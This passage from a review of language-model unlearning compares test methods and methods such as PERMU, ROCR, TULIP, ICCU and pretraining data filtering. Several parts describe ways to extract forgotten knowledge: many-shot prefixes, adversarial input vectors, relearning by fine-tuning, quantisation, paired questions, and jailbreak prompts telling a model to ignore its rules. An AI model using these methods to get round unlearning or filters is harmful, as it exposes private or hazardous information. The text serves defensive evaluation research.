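A simpler explanation is that many models fail on reworded questions because they haven't fully forgotten the answers to the original ones. This fits much of the data from UGBench, where the reduced Harry Potter method had largely failed on the original questions too.

The toy model partly supports this explanation. Raising $\eta$ from 6 to 20 lowers the probability of "Ron" in the distant rewording from 90% to 12%, but it also does more damage to every sentence that resembles $h_1$. The probability of the label "A" stays at 98% however long training lasts. Longer training can therefore make up for low similarity, but not for different tokens unless the deeper layers transfer the change to them.

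Many methods would also stop before they got that far. NPO's updates shrink by design, and keyword replacement's shrink as the model learns to predict the generic labels. Once a model performs well on the training text, more training on that text has little effect on anything else. Gradient ascent keeps changing the model, but in Li and colleagues' experiment the resulting model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating "always".

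Several results show that even thorough forgetting can depend on the form of the text. In Skow and colleagues' Hindi example, unlearning almost eliminated the answer when the question was in one script and hardly affected it in the other. On MUSE's news articles, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that NPO reduced the score for copying passages from 56.3 to 0.3. The score for answering questions about the news fell only from 63.7 to 41.3, while MUSE's retrained model scores 33.1. NPO had closed about 73% of the gap between the original and retrained models, so much of the forgetting carried over to the questions, but almost no copying was left for further training to remove.

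More training would not have solved the problem with unlearning Wu and colleagues' biographies either. They tested a range of strengths, and the models lost the facts they should have kept about as fast as the target facts.

Undertraining is also a poor explanation for the Harry Potter model. The training was meant to stop the model from completing stories with details from the novels. It went on long after the model had largely stopped doing so, yet the model still answered trivia questions about as well as the original Llama 2.

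## How should forgetting be tested?

In a good test, evaluators ask for each fact in many wordings, sample several answers to each wording and check whether the answers are correct. They also ask the original model and a retrained one the same questions. Few published tests include all of these steps.

A test can be wrong in two ways. It can report forgetting that did not happen if its questions don't bring out a fact the model still has, as with the Harry Potter model's Familiarity score. It can also miss forgetting that did happen if the model guesses correctly or the scoring gives credit for a wrong answer. Making a test harsher reduces the first error but increases the second.

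### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L recall measures the share of a reference answer's words that a reply repeats in order. It can produce both errors on a single question. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) prints several models' replies to a TOFU question that asks for an author's name. The reference answer begins "The author born in Tel Aviv, Israel", then gives the date of birth and ends "is named Moshe Ben-David".

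The retrained model, which was never trained on data about this author, repeated the place and date from the question and gave the wrong name, Amos Golan. Its reply shares 10 of the 13 words in the reference answer, so it scores 0.77. A model unlearned with NPO correctly replied, "The full name of the author is Moshe Ben-David," but this shares only 5 words and scores 0.38. No cut-off could class the first reply as forgetting and the second as a leak.

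The problem is smaller when the reference is a single keyword, such as a bus number. For longer answers, researchers increasingly use a language model as a judge. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the reference and the reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. Six people then checked its verdicts on 360 replies. Their judgments matched Gemini's almost perfectly but matched ROUGE scores poorly. However, they saw Gemini's verdict before giving their own, which may have swayed them. Gupta and colleagues' judge got three of ten hand-checked replies wrong, so a good result for one judge doesn't show that another is reliable.

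### One rewording per question

Papers that introduce a new method often test it on one machine-written rewording of each question. Choi and colleagues published the instructions they used to test SAUL, which stops training the model to forget once its loss on the forget set passes a chosen threshold. They gave a GPT model nine rules for rewording the questions, including keeping the meaning and the correct answer, changing the sentence structure, copying no more than three words in a row, and neither adding nor removing information.

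They checked the rewordings by measuring word overlap, which was moderate, and similarity of meaning, which averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical. Neither check establishes that a reworded question means the same as the original. One of their three published examples turns a question about how Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender into one about how she classifies "herself", which hints at the answer. Another changes the birth date 05/11/1991 to May 11, but the original may have meant 5 November, since TOFU puts the day first in at least one other date.

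The table shows the share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-5.1, after Llama 3.2 1B unlearned 40 TOFU questions.

| Model or method | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.5% | 50% |
| PDU | 8% | 37% |
| SAUL | about 1% | 1.5% |

The paper prints SAUL's first score as 0.01, which probably means 1%. It can't mean 0.01%, because five runs on 40 questions give scores in steps of half a percentage point.

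One rewording was enough to reveal a weakness in PDU. After unlearning, the model kept a tenth of the original model's score on the original wording but nearly three-quarters on the reworded questions. When Choi and colleagues unlearned 400 questions instead, the model unlearned with PDU scored about 1% on both wordings, so this weakness depends on the setting.

SAUL's low score is harder to interpret. The original model could answer only half of the 40 reworded questions, so the other half provide little evidence of whether SAUL made the model forget. The 400-question version is firmer evidence, because SAUL again scored 1.5% while the original model scored 67%. Choi and colleagues also chose their settings using only the original questions, so they didn't tune the method to the rewordings.

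Testing one rewording can refute the conclusion that SAUL's forgetting doesn't depend on how the questions are worded, but it can't establish it. If each of 15 rewordings had an independent 1.5% chance of bringing out a fact, about 20% of the facts would come out at least once.

### Counting the worst answer

Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. Their test set, LPF (Less Prominent Facts), has 100 questions about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars. The answers are specific details, such as names, dates, places and the 73 seconds that Challenger flew before it broke apart.

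Three small language models each wrote five rewordings of every question. The researchers asked each rewording alone and again after three answered questions from the retain set, which encourage the tested model to answer. This gave about 30 versions per fact.

Compared with asking each question once, this test raised the original Llama 3.2 3B's score by 31 percentage points and the unlearned models' scores by up to 43. On RWKU, with nine rewordings, the original Phi-3 Mini gained 17 points and the unlearned versions gained 6 to 28. Much of the increase comes from giving any model more chances. Only the part of an unlearned model's gain that exceeds the original's suggests that unlearning failed to carry over to reworded questions.

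The next table gives the LPF results. The win rate compares a model's general answers with the original model's, and 0.5 means a judge found them equally good.

| Model or method | Facts recalled in any version | Retain set, average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50% | 0.10 |
| DPO | 32% | 54% | 0.42 |
| RMU | 12% | 59% | 0.37 |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 0.27 |
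| GradDiff | 2% | 47% | 0.22 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 |

Each method had trained on five other rewordings of every question, which probably helped it pass.

JensUn is Singh and colleagues' own method. It trains the model to answer "No idea" on the forget set and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. For both, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model gives the first refusal token a probability of $q$, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

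$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

compared with $2(1-q)$ for the usual loss. When $q$ is 0.1%, these come to about 0.007 and 2. JensUn therefore starts with very small changes, which gives the retain-set term time to correct any damage.

Other results for JensUn are less favourable. On RWKU, it lowered the worst-case score on questions from 79% to 6%, but it also lowered the score for neighbouring facts from 61% to 42%. *Learning What to Forget* found that JensUn destroyed nearly all the related knowledge on TOFU. Singh and colleagues report that only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related questions were refusals or otherwise degenerate, but the questions were the 400 in the retain set, which JensUn had trained on.

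Their relearning experiment also shows how much a worst-case test can miss. Tested with about 30 versions of each question, the GradDiff model recalled 2% of the facts before further training and 51% after training on unrelated data, so the first test had missed roughly half of the facts. The JensUn model's recall rose only from 0% to 3%. Training on LPF's retain set raised it to 23%, but only to 3% when unlearning had run twice as long.

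### Asking the same question again

Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Chatbots usually sample instead. The temperature setting controls how evenly they spread their choices, and the top-p setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach $p$.

Sampling can produce an answer that greedy decoding misses. In one example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the answer begins with an unlikely "1", but once the model has picked that token, it assigns high probability to the "3" and "years" that follow.

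Their measure, leak@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers reveals the fact. If every answer has the same independent chance $p$ of revealing it, this is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each answer has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. To estimate leak@k without assuming a value for the per-answer chance $p$, the researchers generate 200 answers and calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ answers would include a leak. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as ROUGE, leak@k is the expected highest score among the $k$ answers.

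The formula applies to one question, not to an average over many. If 5% of questions leaked every time and the rest never did, the average leak rate would be 5% per answer, and the share of questions that leaked at least once in 20 answers would also be 5%. Real results fall between this case and the formula's result.

The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested Llama 3.2 1B on 400 forgotten TOFU questions. A separate language model checked whether each answer implied the reference answer. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimisation problems, and is unrelated to the BLUR relearning tests. RULE, the paper's new method, repeatedly samples the model's answers and adds the leaks to the forget set.

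| Model or method | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 65% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| Retrained model | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 37% | 55% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The retrained model "leaked" 62% of the answers although it had never seen them. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat BLUR-NPO's 55% as a failure, but it is lower than the retrained model's score. For NPO, Skow and colleagues' residual access is a more useful measure. NPO keeps about 31% of the gap between the original and retrained models with one sampled answer and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling reveals more of what NPO left behind, but much less than the rise from 21% to 75% suggests.

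RULE scores 4%, far below the retrained model, so it too behaves unlike a model that was never trained on the data. It also searches for leaks using the test questions, so the result doesn't measure how well it would work on new wordings.

On MUSE's news articles, the highest ROUGE score among 128 answers averaged 0.97 for the original model, 0.94 for NPO, 0.79 for BLUR-NPO and 0.68 for RULE. These scores, too, need comparing with a retrained model's, as one example suggests. When asked which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland, the retrained model also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

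On WMDP's biology questions, the RMU model was more likely to choose the right letter at least once when researchers drew more samples. This would happen with any model that varies its answers, because random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Free-form answers avoid that problem, and RMU leaked more there as well when sampling was highly random. NPO stayed at 26% however many answers the researchers drew, but it was producing gibberish. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO chose it more than 90% of the time.

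How much a model leaks depends heavily on the sampling settings. With top-p at 0.2, leaks on TOFU hardly increased even at a high temperature, because the model could choose only among its few most likely tokens. A company that hosts a model could restrict sampling this way, but anyone with the weights could remove the restriction.

### Asking about two people at once

Tests usually keep questions about forgotten subjects separate from questions about retained ones. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% kept the two separate. A method can pass such a test by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart.

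Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. In their example, the first question is who was born in Astana on a certain date (Nikolai Abilov), and the second is who was born in Accra on another date (Adwoa Ampomah). The retrained model got the first wrong and the second right.

A model unlearned with a version of DPO refused to answer either question in the pair. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, let the pair through and named both authors. Across the whole set, both methods more often treated the pair as something to refuse, and their scores on the retained half fell sharply. Gradient ascent scored lower than these methods on the retained questions alone, but pairing hardly changed its score. Testing the questions separately, as is usual, would therefore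 have missed its one advantage.

The same group was also the first to try the "SARS-CoV-2" swap that Dang and colleagues later used. After the swap, an RMU model's accuracy fell to near chance, while the original Zephyr generally did slightly better.

Developers can also tailor a method to the test. Thaker and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a filter that returned a refusal whenever a TOFU question or answer contained a forgotten author's full name. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the questions about retained authors. It missed only one question-answer pair, which gave just the author's surname.

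ECO's early WMDP classifier relied on a line naming the subject, which the testing software put before every question. Only the retained subjects had "college" in their names. With that line, the classifier perfectly separated questions to be forgotten from those to be retained. When the researchers removed it, accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. They recommend testing on question formats that developers have not seen.

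### The case against worst-case tests

In a worst-case test, a single lucky guess counts as a failure to forget. Singh and colleagues point out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or no, such as whether an author's books are available in other languages. A model that guesses at random will almost certainly get such a question right in at least one of 15 rewordings. LPF avoids yes-or-no questions, but even small chances add up over repeated attempts. A model with a 2% chance of guessing a name on each attempt would have a 45% chance of guessing it at least once in 30 independent attempts.

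Judge errors add up in the same way. A judge that accepted 1% of wrong answers would falsely flag about 26% of forgotten facts as leaked after 30 independent attempts at each. JensUn's score of zero suggests Gemini almost never accepts "No idea" as correct. The score doesn't show how often Gemini would accept a plausible wrong name, which is what a retrained model tends to produce.

Models that refuse therefore get better worst-case scores than models that behave as though they had never seen the data. SAUL's results on the Harry Potter books show that the same problem can arise even without a worst-case test. Its score on questions about the books fell to 0.8, while the retrained model scored 28.9. Choi and colleagues count the lower score as better, although a model that never read the novels would have answered far more of those questions.

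Testing a retrained model with the same versions and number of attempts would show how much of a worst-case score comes from guessing and judge error. LPF has no such model, because its facts come from pretraining. Thaker and colleagues recommend studying data added in fine-tuning, as TOFU does, although this makes a test less realistic.

They also ask researchers to state what an attacker can do, including how many questions the attacker can ask and whether they have the model's weights. The number of attempts a test should make depends on these abilities. A leak rate of one in 100 may be tolerable for a plot detail, but it offers little protection for a home address, because anyone who wants the address can ask 100 times.

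## Which changes make forgetting carry over to new wordings?

No method for changing an already trained model makes forgetting carry over to every wording. Better replacement labels and edits inside the network help with reworded questions, but much of the knowledge survives when the answer takes another form or the question leaves out the subject's usual name. Filters that screen questions handle rewording and translation well, but they leave the knowledge in the model. Leaving the data out of training avoids the problem for anything the model never sees, if developers know in advance what to leave out.

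### Many strangers instead of one

Liu and colleagues kept the idea behind keyword replacement and changed how it produces the labels. They start from a causal account of why a model completes a sentence correctly. In "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", the facts of Wattenbach's life determine both the year in the prompt and the answer, "Rantzau". Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. The standard correction averages over every value the confounder could have had:

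$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the next token and $e$ is one possible life story for Wattenbach. The notation $do(X=x)$ means that someone sets the prompt directly, so the prompt is not evidence about which life story is true.

The model has learned only one life story for Wattenbach, but it can generate others for different names. Liu and colleagues replace his name with that of an obscure or invented person, such as "Paul Marston", and instruct the original model to complete a passage about that person. They then move any probability the model assigns to "Paul Marston" back to "Wilhelm Wattenbach". They repeat this with 20 names, average the predictions, and fine-tune the model to match the average. The original method corresponds to using only one replacement name.

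Changing the name back solves the problem Eldan and Russinovich had, where Harry introduced himself as Jon. When Liu and colleagues left this step out and used "Donald Trump" as the substitute for the actress Dany Robin, the model answered a question about her birth name with Trump's.

Averaging over many substitute names makes the model more likely to say that it has no information. Suppose that, for each of 20 substitute names, the model gives 85% of the probability to a different town and 10% to saying that it has no information. After averaging, each town has about 4%, while "no information" stays at 10% and becomes the most likely reply. These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues saw the same effect. GPT-4 judged that 84% of their final model's replies said the information was unavailable, compared with 49% for the earlier version of the method. The training text was Wikipedia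 pages, so this behaviour carried over from prose to questions.

The main test used lesser-known people whom Llama 2 7B could already answer questions about. The table gives results for forgetting two people at a time, averaged over five pairs. The score combines a measure of word overlap and GPT-4's rating of how well a reply avoids revealing the facts, and 100 is best. One attack puts up to 100 answered questions about other people before the real question. The other adds vectors to the input and adjusts them until the model begins its reply cooperatively.

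| Test | Earlier version | New version, one name | New version, 20 names | Instruction to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 76 | 87 | 86 | 83 |
| In Spanish | 76 | 84 | 84 | 90 |
| In French | 70 | 88 | 87 | 85 |
| Answered questions first | 71 | 90 | 87 | 5 |
| Adjusted vectors | 75 | 73 | 76 | 30 |

The "earlier version" is Liu and colleagues' own reconstruction, which replaces names but has no reinforced model. Their changes raised its score by 10 points or more on plain questions and by about 16 under the first attack, but made almost no difference under the second. Using 20 names instead of one didn't improve forgetting, so the gains came from changing the name back and from the added instruction. Instructing the model to forget only hides the knowledge, so that method's score collapsed under both attacks.

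Aliases did not lower the score either. For nine people with a second name, such as José Batlle y Ordóñez ("Pepe Batlle"), the 20-name version scored 84 with the usual name and 89 with the alias. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the original model may have associated fewer facts with "Pepe Batlle" than with his usual name, and some aliases appeared in the training pages.

On the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors, both new versions passed the statistical comparison with the retrained model, but the earlier version failed. The one-name version came closer to the retrained model, because averaging spreads probability across several answers, while a retrained model tends to be confident in a wrong one. Developers may therefore have to choose between a model whose answers show uncertainty and one that behaves like a retrained model, the standard for true forgetting.

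The method took less than ten minutes to train on two GPUs and needed no retain set, though general performance fell a little. But Liu and colleagues chose people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They considered it impractical to remove celebrities without damaging the model, because so many documents mention them. Harry Potter would be a much harder subject. Their tests also don't cover multiple choice, indirect questions or relearning, which defeated many other methods.

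### Noise in place of a name

Wang and colleagues' method, PERMU, uses random noise instead of a substitute name. It finds the words in a question that most affect the model's answer, usually the subject's name. It then adds noise to those words' embeddings and records what the model predicts.

Their illustration is the question "What sport does Lionel Messi play?" The original model gives "soccer" a probability of 83% and "football" 12%. With noise on the name, the most likely next token is "the", at 57%, and "soccer" falls below 1%. PERMU then subtracts a fraction of the original predictions and trains the model to match the result:

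$$p_{\text{target}} = p_{\text{noisy}} - C\,p_{\text{original}}$$

Wang and colleagues set $C$ to 0.1. Because "football" also had a high original probability, the subtraction lowers its probability along with that of "soccer", which should prevent the squeezing effect.

The table shows answer probabilities for reworded TOFU questions with Llama 2 7B. The last column gives the best result among the 13 existing methods.

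| Questions to forget | Retrained model | PERMU | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 18% | 29% (gradient ascent) |
| 200 | 12% | 32% | 53% (reduced Harry Potter method) |
| 400 | 12% | 41% | 41% (ULD) |

PERMU nearly matches the retrained model when it has only 40 questions to forget. With 200, it leaves more than twice the retrained model's probability, and with 400 it does no better than ULD.

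PERMU appears to generalise better partly because it produces stronger forgetting overall. It left an answer probability of 39% on the 200 questions in their original wording. Using ULD's scores again as a stand-in for the original model's, PERMU's residual access is about 0.29 on the original wording and 0.37 on the reworded questions, compared with about 0.79 on both for the reduced Harry Potter method. PERMU therefore removed far more knowledge than that method, but slightly less on the reworded questions than on the originals.

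The forgetting is weaker still when a question changes more than its phrasing. In tests with Phi-1.3B, PERMU left answer probabilities of 75% for aliases, 55% for reversed relations and 68% for questions that needed one more step, compared with 17% to 19% for the retrained model. The alias result suggests that the forgetting stays tied to the name that received the noise. A plain instruction to forget did better on aliases, at 49%.

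PERMU also damages knowledge that the model should keep. After the model forgot the 200 questions, its answer probability for the other TOFU authors was 85%, compared with 94% to 99% for the 13 existing methods. Finding the most influential words also raises the time per training step from about 24 seconds to 156. Adding noise only to the name avoids this search and works about as well, scoring 30% on the reworded questions and 88% on the other authors.

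### Turning one person into another

Questions about Stephen King can be worded in many ways, but most of them make the model represent King internally. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* therefore proposes changing that representation. Its method, ROCR, redirects the model from one person to another, so that a question about King draws on knowledge of, for example, Donald Trump.

The edit changes one weight matrix in an early layer. This matrix turns an activation $k$ into an output $v$ that the layer adds to its running representation of the text. ROCR runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the activations at the last token of the name to get $k_f$. It then calculates the output $v_r$ that would move the representation from King to Trump, and alters the matrix so that $k_f$ produces $v_r$ instead of its old output, $v_f$. The change has rank one,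 so it adds a multiple of the same vector to every output.

To protect other knowledge, a projection $P$ keeps the edit away from directions that ordinary Wikipedia text uses. Working through the paper's solution for some other activation $k$ shows that the edit shifts its output by

$$\frac{k_f^\top P k}{1 + k_f^\top P k_f}\,(v_r - v_f)$$

As in the toy output layer, the effect depends on similarity. If $k_f^\top P k_f$ is 9, King's own activation gets 90% of the shift. A phrase for which $k_f^\top P k$ is 3 gets 30%, and one for which it is 0 gets none.

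The table gives ROCR's results on ORT with Llama 3 8B, with matched formats side by side.

| | Direct question | Spelled-out answer | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability before | 46% | 42% | 77% | 71% |
| Answer probability after | 13% | 30% | 31% | 54% |
| Relative loss, forget set | 71% | 29% | 60% | 24.5% |
| Relative loss, retain set | 3% | 2% | 8% | 3% |

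ROCR removed more of the target knowledge than gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning or DPO in all four formats, and it damaged the retain set less in nearly all of them. But on multiple choice, it lowered accuracy only about 38% of the way to chance, compared with 31% for gradient ascent.

ROCR is meant to achieve form independence, where forgetting carries over to new wordings, but these results don't show much progress towards it. After subtracting the retain set's losses, its effect on multiple choice is about 41% of its effect on the matching fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 42% for gradient ascent and 40% for NPO. ROCR's forgetting carried over somewhat better to spelled-out answers, at 40% compared with about 30% for the other two methods. ROCR mostly makes the model forget more, while the share of forgetting that fails to carry over stays about the same.

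The edit probably still depends on the name too, since $k_f$ comes from the name's last token. One published prompt calls him "Stephen Edwin King", and the edited model describes a businessman and president, but this alias ends in the same word. A question about the author of the book with Jack Torrance in it doesn't name King. In Shah and colleagues' example of such a question, the model identified *The Shining* in its early layers and King only in later ones. An edit that acts on the name in an early layer would probably not affect the answer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

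The answers can also mix up the original person and the replacement. After the redirection to Trump, the model named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel and wrote that the family of "Stephen King (later known as Donald Trump)" had settled in Queens. These replies reveal nothing about King's life, but there is no reason to expect a retrained model to merge the two men, and false statements about a living person could create a new problem for a developer trying to protect privacy.

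ROCR's great advantage is speed. Once the projection exists, an edit takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

### Removing the answer where it forms

Other methods redirect the model's activations towards a refusal. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) averages a layer's activations on questions the model already declines, such as questions about imaginary countries. It then subtracts the average for the forget set and trains the layer to add this difference whenever the layer processes a question from that set. The model then responds that it cannot determine the answer.

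LUNAR uses one layer for the whole forget set. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer suits every question. The researchers took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on all of TOFU and one retrained without 5% of it. On its own, the retrained model predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers, mostly because ordinary phrasing is easy to predict. They then copied a single activation vector from the first model into the same layer of the second. With the right layer, the retrained model predicted every token correctly.

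So the answer already exists in the middle of the network, and the later layers only need general language ability to read it out. The layer at which this first works varies widely from one token to the next. TULIP estimates it by applying the model's output layer to each earlier layer and finding the point from which the right token stays on top. It then trains the activation $h$ at that point to be at right angles to the token's output weights $w_t$, by minimising

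$$\left(\frac{h \cdot w_t}{\|h\|\,\|w_t\|}\right)^2$$

In the toy output layer, this would bring the logit of "Ron" to zero in that context. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values.

Kim and colleagues tested the resulting model on reworded questions and at reduced numerical precision. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding can undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.42. If the possible stored values are 0.125 apart, as they might be with 4 bits, both weights round to 0.375 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the steps are much finer, so the change is preserved.

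The table gives forget quality on 5% of TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs. A value below 0.05 indicates that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one.

| Method | Original | Reworded | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

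Rewording the questions hardly affected TULIP's score but lowered NPO's almost to the threshold. At 4-bit precision, TULIP lost its lead. Its score of 0.30 was not meaningfully different from NPO's 0.24, because NPO's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.28. Kim and colleagues suspect that a change along a single direction is too small and local to survive coarse rounding.

WMDP provides better evidence that the forgetting carries over, because the training used documents and the test used multiple-choice questions. TULIP lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on computer security from 43% to 27%, close to guessing. On biology, accuracy fell from 65% to 37%, which leaves about 30% of the original advantage over guessing. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, also fell from 59% to 53%.

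TULIP's large advantage over RMU on WMDP could come partly from a weak RMU baseline. Kim and colleagues' version of RMU lowered the biology score only to 45%, while Pan and Wang's RMU version of the same model scored 32% with an MMLU score of 54%, though the two setups may differ in other ways.

TULIP, published in September 2026, was tested for robustness only on one set of rewordings and at the two levels of precision. It also trains against the particular token that begins or continues each answer. Its success on multiple choice suggests that this matters less than the toy model would predict, but spelled-out answers, aliases and relearning would be harder tests.

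### Refusing the question

If changing the weights can't cover every wording, a developer can leave the weights unchanged and try to recognise questions about the topic to be forgotten. The recogniser then has to generalise to new wordings too.

*ICCU* compares two versions of this approach. The simpler one, a guardrail classifier, embeds the question with a language model, then uses a linear classifier to decide whether the question concerns the forget set. The linear classifier is trained on labelled questions, some about the forget set and some not.

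ICCU sorts the forget set into clusters with a multilingual embedding model. A language model then writes one refusal rule for each cluster, such as a rule against requests for instructions on making hazardous agents. When a question arrives, the system calculates its average distance from the $k$ nearest cluster centres:

$$d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\,(1 - e_q \cdot c)$$

Here $e_q$ is the question's embedding and each $c$ is the centre of a cluster, all scaled to length 1. If $d$ is above a threshold, the model answers normally. Otherwise a language model checks whether the question falls under any of the rules for the nearest clusters.

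The table shows how often each system refused questions about TOFU authors it should block, with 10% of the authors in the forget set.

| Form of the question | Guardrail classifier | ICCU | ICCU, authors it should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 92.5% | 0.6% |
| Reworded | 92% | 94% | 1.4% |
| French | 49% | 94% | 1.8% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% | 1.0% |
| Russian | 11% | 94.5% | 4.9% |

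The classifier makes no errors on the questions it was trained on and slightly more when they are reworded, but it misses nearly nine in ten questions in Portuguese or Russian. ICCU's multilingual embeddings place a translated question near the original, so its refusal rate barely changes. Two common jailbreak prompts, which told the model to play an unrestricted character or ignore its rules, did not lower the rate either. The drawback is that ICCU refuses a few questions unnecessarily, most often in Russian.

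A refusal rate doesn't show what happens to the questions the model doesn't refuse. The ICCU paper measures this on WMDP with a version that handles refusal and answering in one step. Llama 3 8B's biology accuracy fell from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 61% to 58%. None of the fine-tuned models tested in the paper achieved as good a balance.

These questions are still openly about the forbidden subject. A question that combined a forgotten author with a permitted one, like the pairs in Thaker and colleagues' test, would lie further from the cluster centres and might go undetected. The same may be true of a question that refers to the subject indirectly, through other facts.

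The system adds about a tenth of a second when a question needs the second check. It handles new requests by adding rules, and developers can delete a rule to restore access. But the knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter.

### Leaving the data out

If a model never learned a fact, rewording a question can't elicit it. Developers can try to keep the model from learning the fact by filtering the data before the first training run.

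In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter begins with keywords, like Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary, but uses them to select documents instead of rewriting them. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, ModernBERT, which judged the whole text. Trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, the classifier could clear, for example, harmless biology that mentioned pathogens.

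The first stage, a word search, needs little computation and cleared about 92% of the documents without further checks. Only the rest went to the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch with two versions of the filter:

| Version | Main training data | Final training stage |
|---|---|---|
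| Strong | Keywords only, removing 8.4% of documents | Keywords only, removing 9.4% |
| Weak | Keywords only, removing 8.4% | Keywords, then classifier, removing 5.0% |

The strong filter discards every document the keywords flag. In the final stage, the classifier restored nearly half of those documents. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. By comparison, 100 steps on general web pages were usually enough to restore the unlearned models in Doshi and Stickland's experiments.

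Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. This helped against information in the prompt, but none of their defences resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

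The keyword stage could also introduce its own dependence on wording, because a document that explains a dangerous technique in everyday words, with fewer than two listed terms, goes straight into the training data. Whether this matters depends on how much the model can learn from what the filter misses, and later papers give different impressions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies reliable labelling at this scale as the main obstacle. It proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training and then removing those weights, which tolerates labelling errors better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more optimistic and find that filtering can withstand mislabelled data if the training run is large enough.

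Rathi and Radford also filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tested this on medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering removed as much of the unwanted ability as document filtering and did less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size. In their largest models, filtering slowed learning of the medical material by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

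The most recent work, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), returns to gradient ascent. It alternates ordinary training on filtered data with gradient ascent on the unwanted subject, so that the model learns to suppress the subject from the start. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on PubMed, a database of such papers, as one trained with filtering alone. Suppression during training also made medical knowledge harder to acquire than unlearning a finished model did.

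These experiments measure how hard it is to learn a subject. Unlike ORT, none of them compares different wordings of the same question. The reason to expect filtering to carry over to new wordings is that the model never learned the fact, which holds only to the extent that the filter caught the sources of that fact.

Filtering also happens too early for many purposes. Developers can list hazardous subjects before training, but they can't know who will later ask for their data to be erased. Handling those requests by filtering means retraining the model, and Eldan and Russinovich were looking for a way to avoid that expense.

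### The five approaches side by side

The results below come from different models and test sets, so they can't rank the approaches precisely.

| Approach | What it changes | How far forgetting carries over | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better replacement (Liu and colleagues) | The labels, using up to 20 substitute names | From prose to questions, other languages and a few aliases | Tested on obscure people; a small loss of general ability |
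| Wider suppression (Wang and colleagues) | The labels, using noise and subtraction | Partly to rewording (32%, against 12% for the retrained model); poorly to aliases | Damage to retained facts; slow in its full version |
| Internal redirection (ROCR and TULIP) | Weights that represent the person or form the answer | ROCR: well to direct questions, only 24.5% removed on multiple choice. TULIP: well to rewording | ROCR probably depends on the name; TULIP loses its lead at 4 bits |
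| Blocking (*ICCU*) | Nothing in the weights | To rewording and translation, with 92.5% or more refused | Useless if someone removes the filter |
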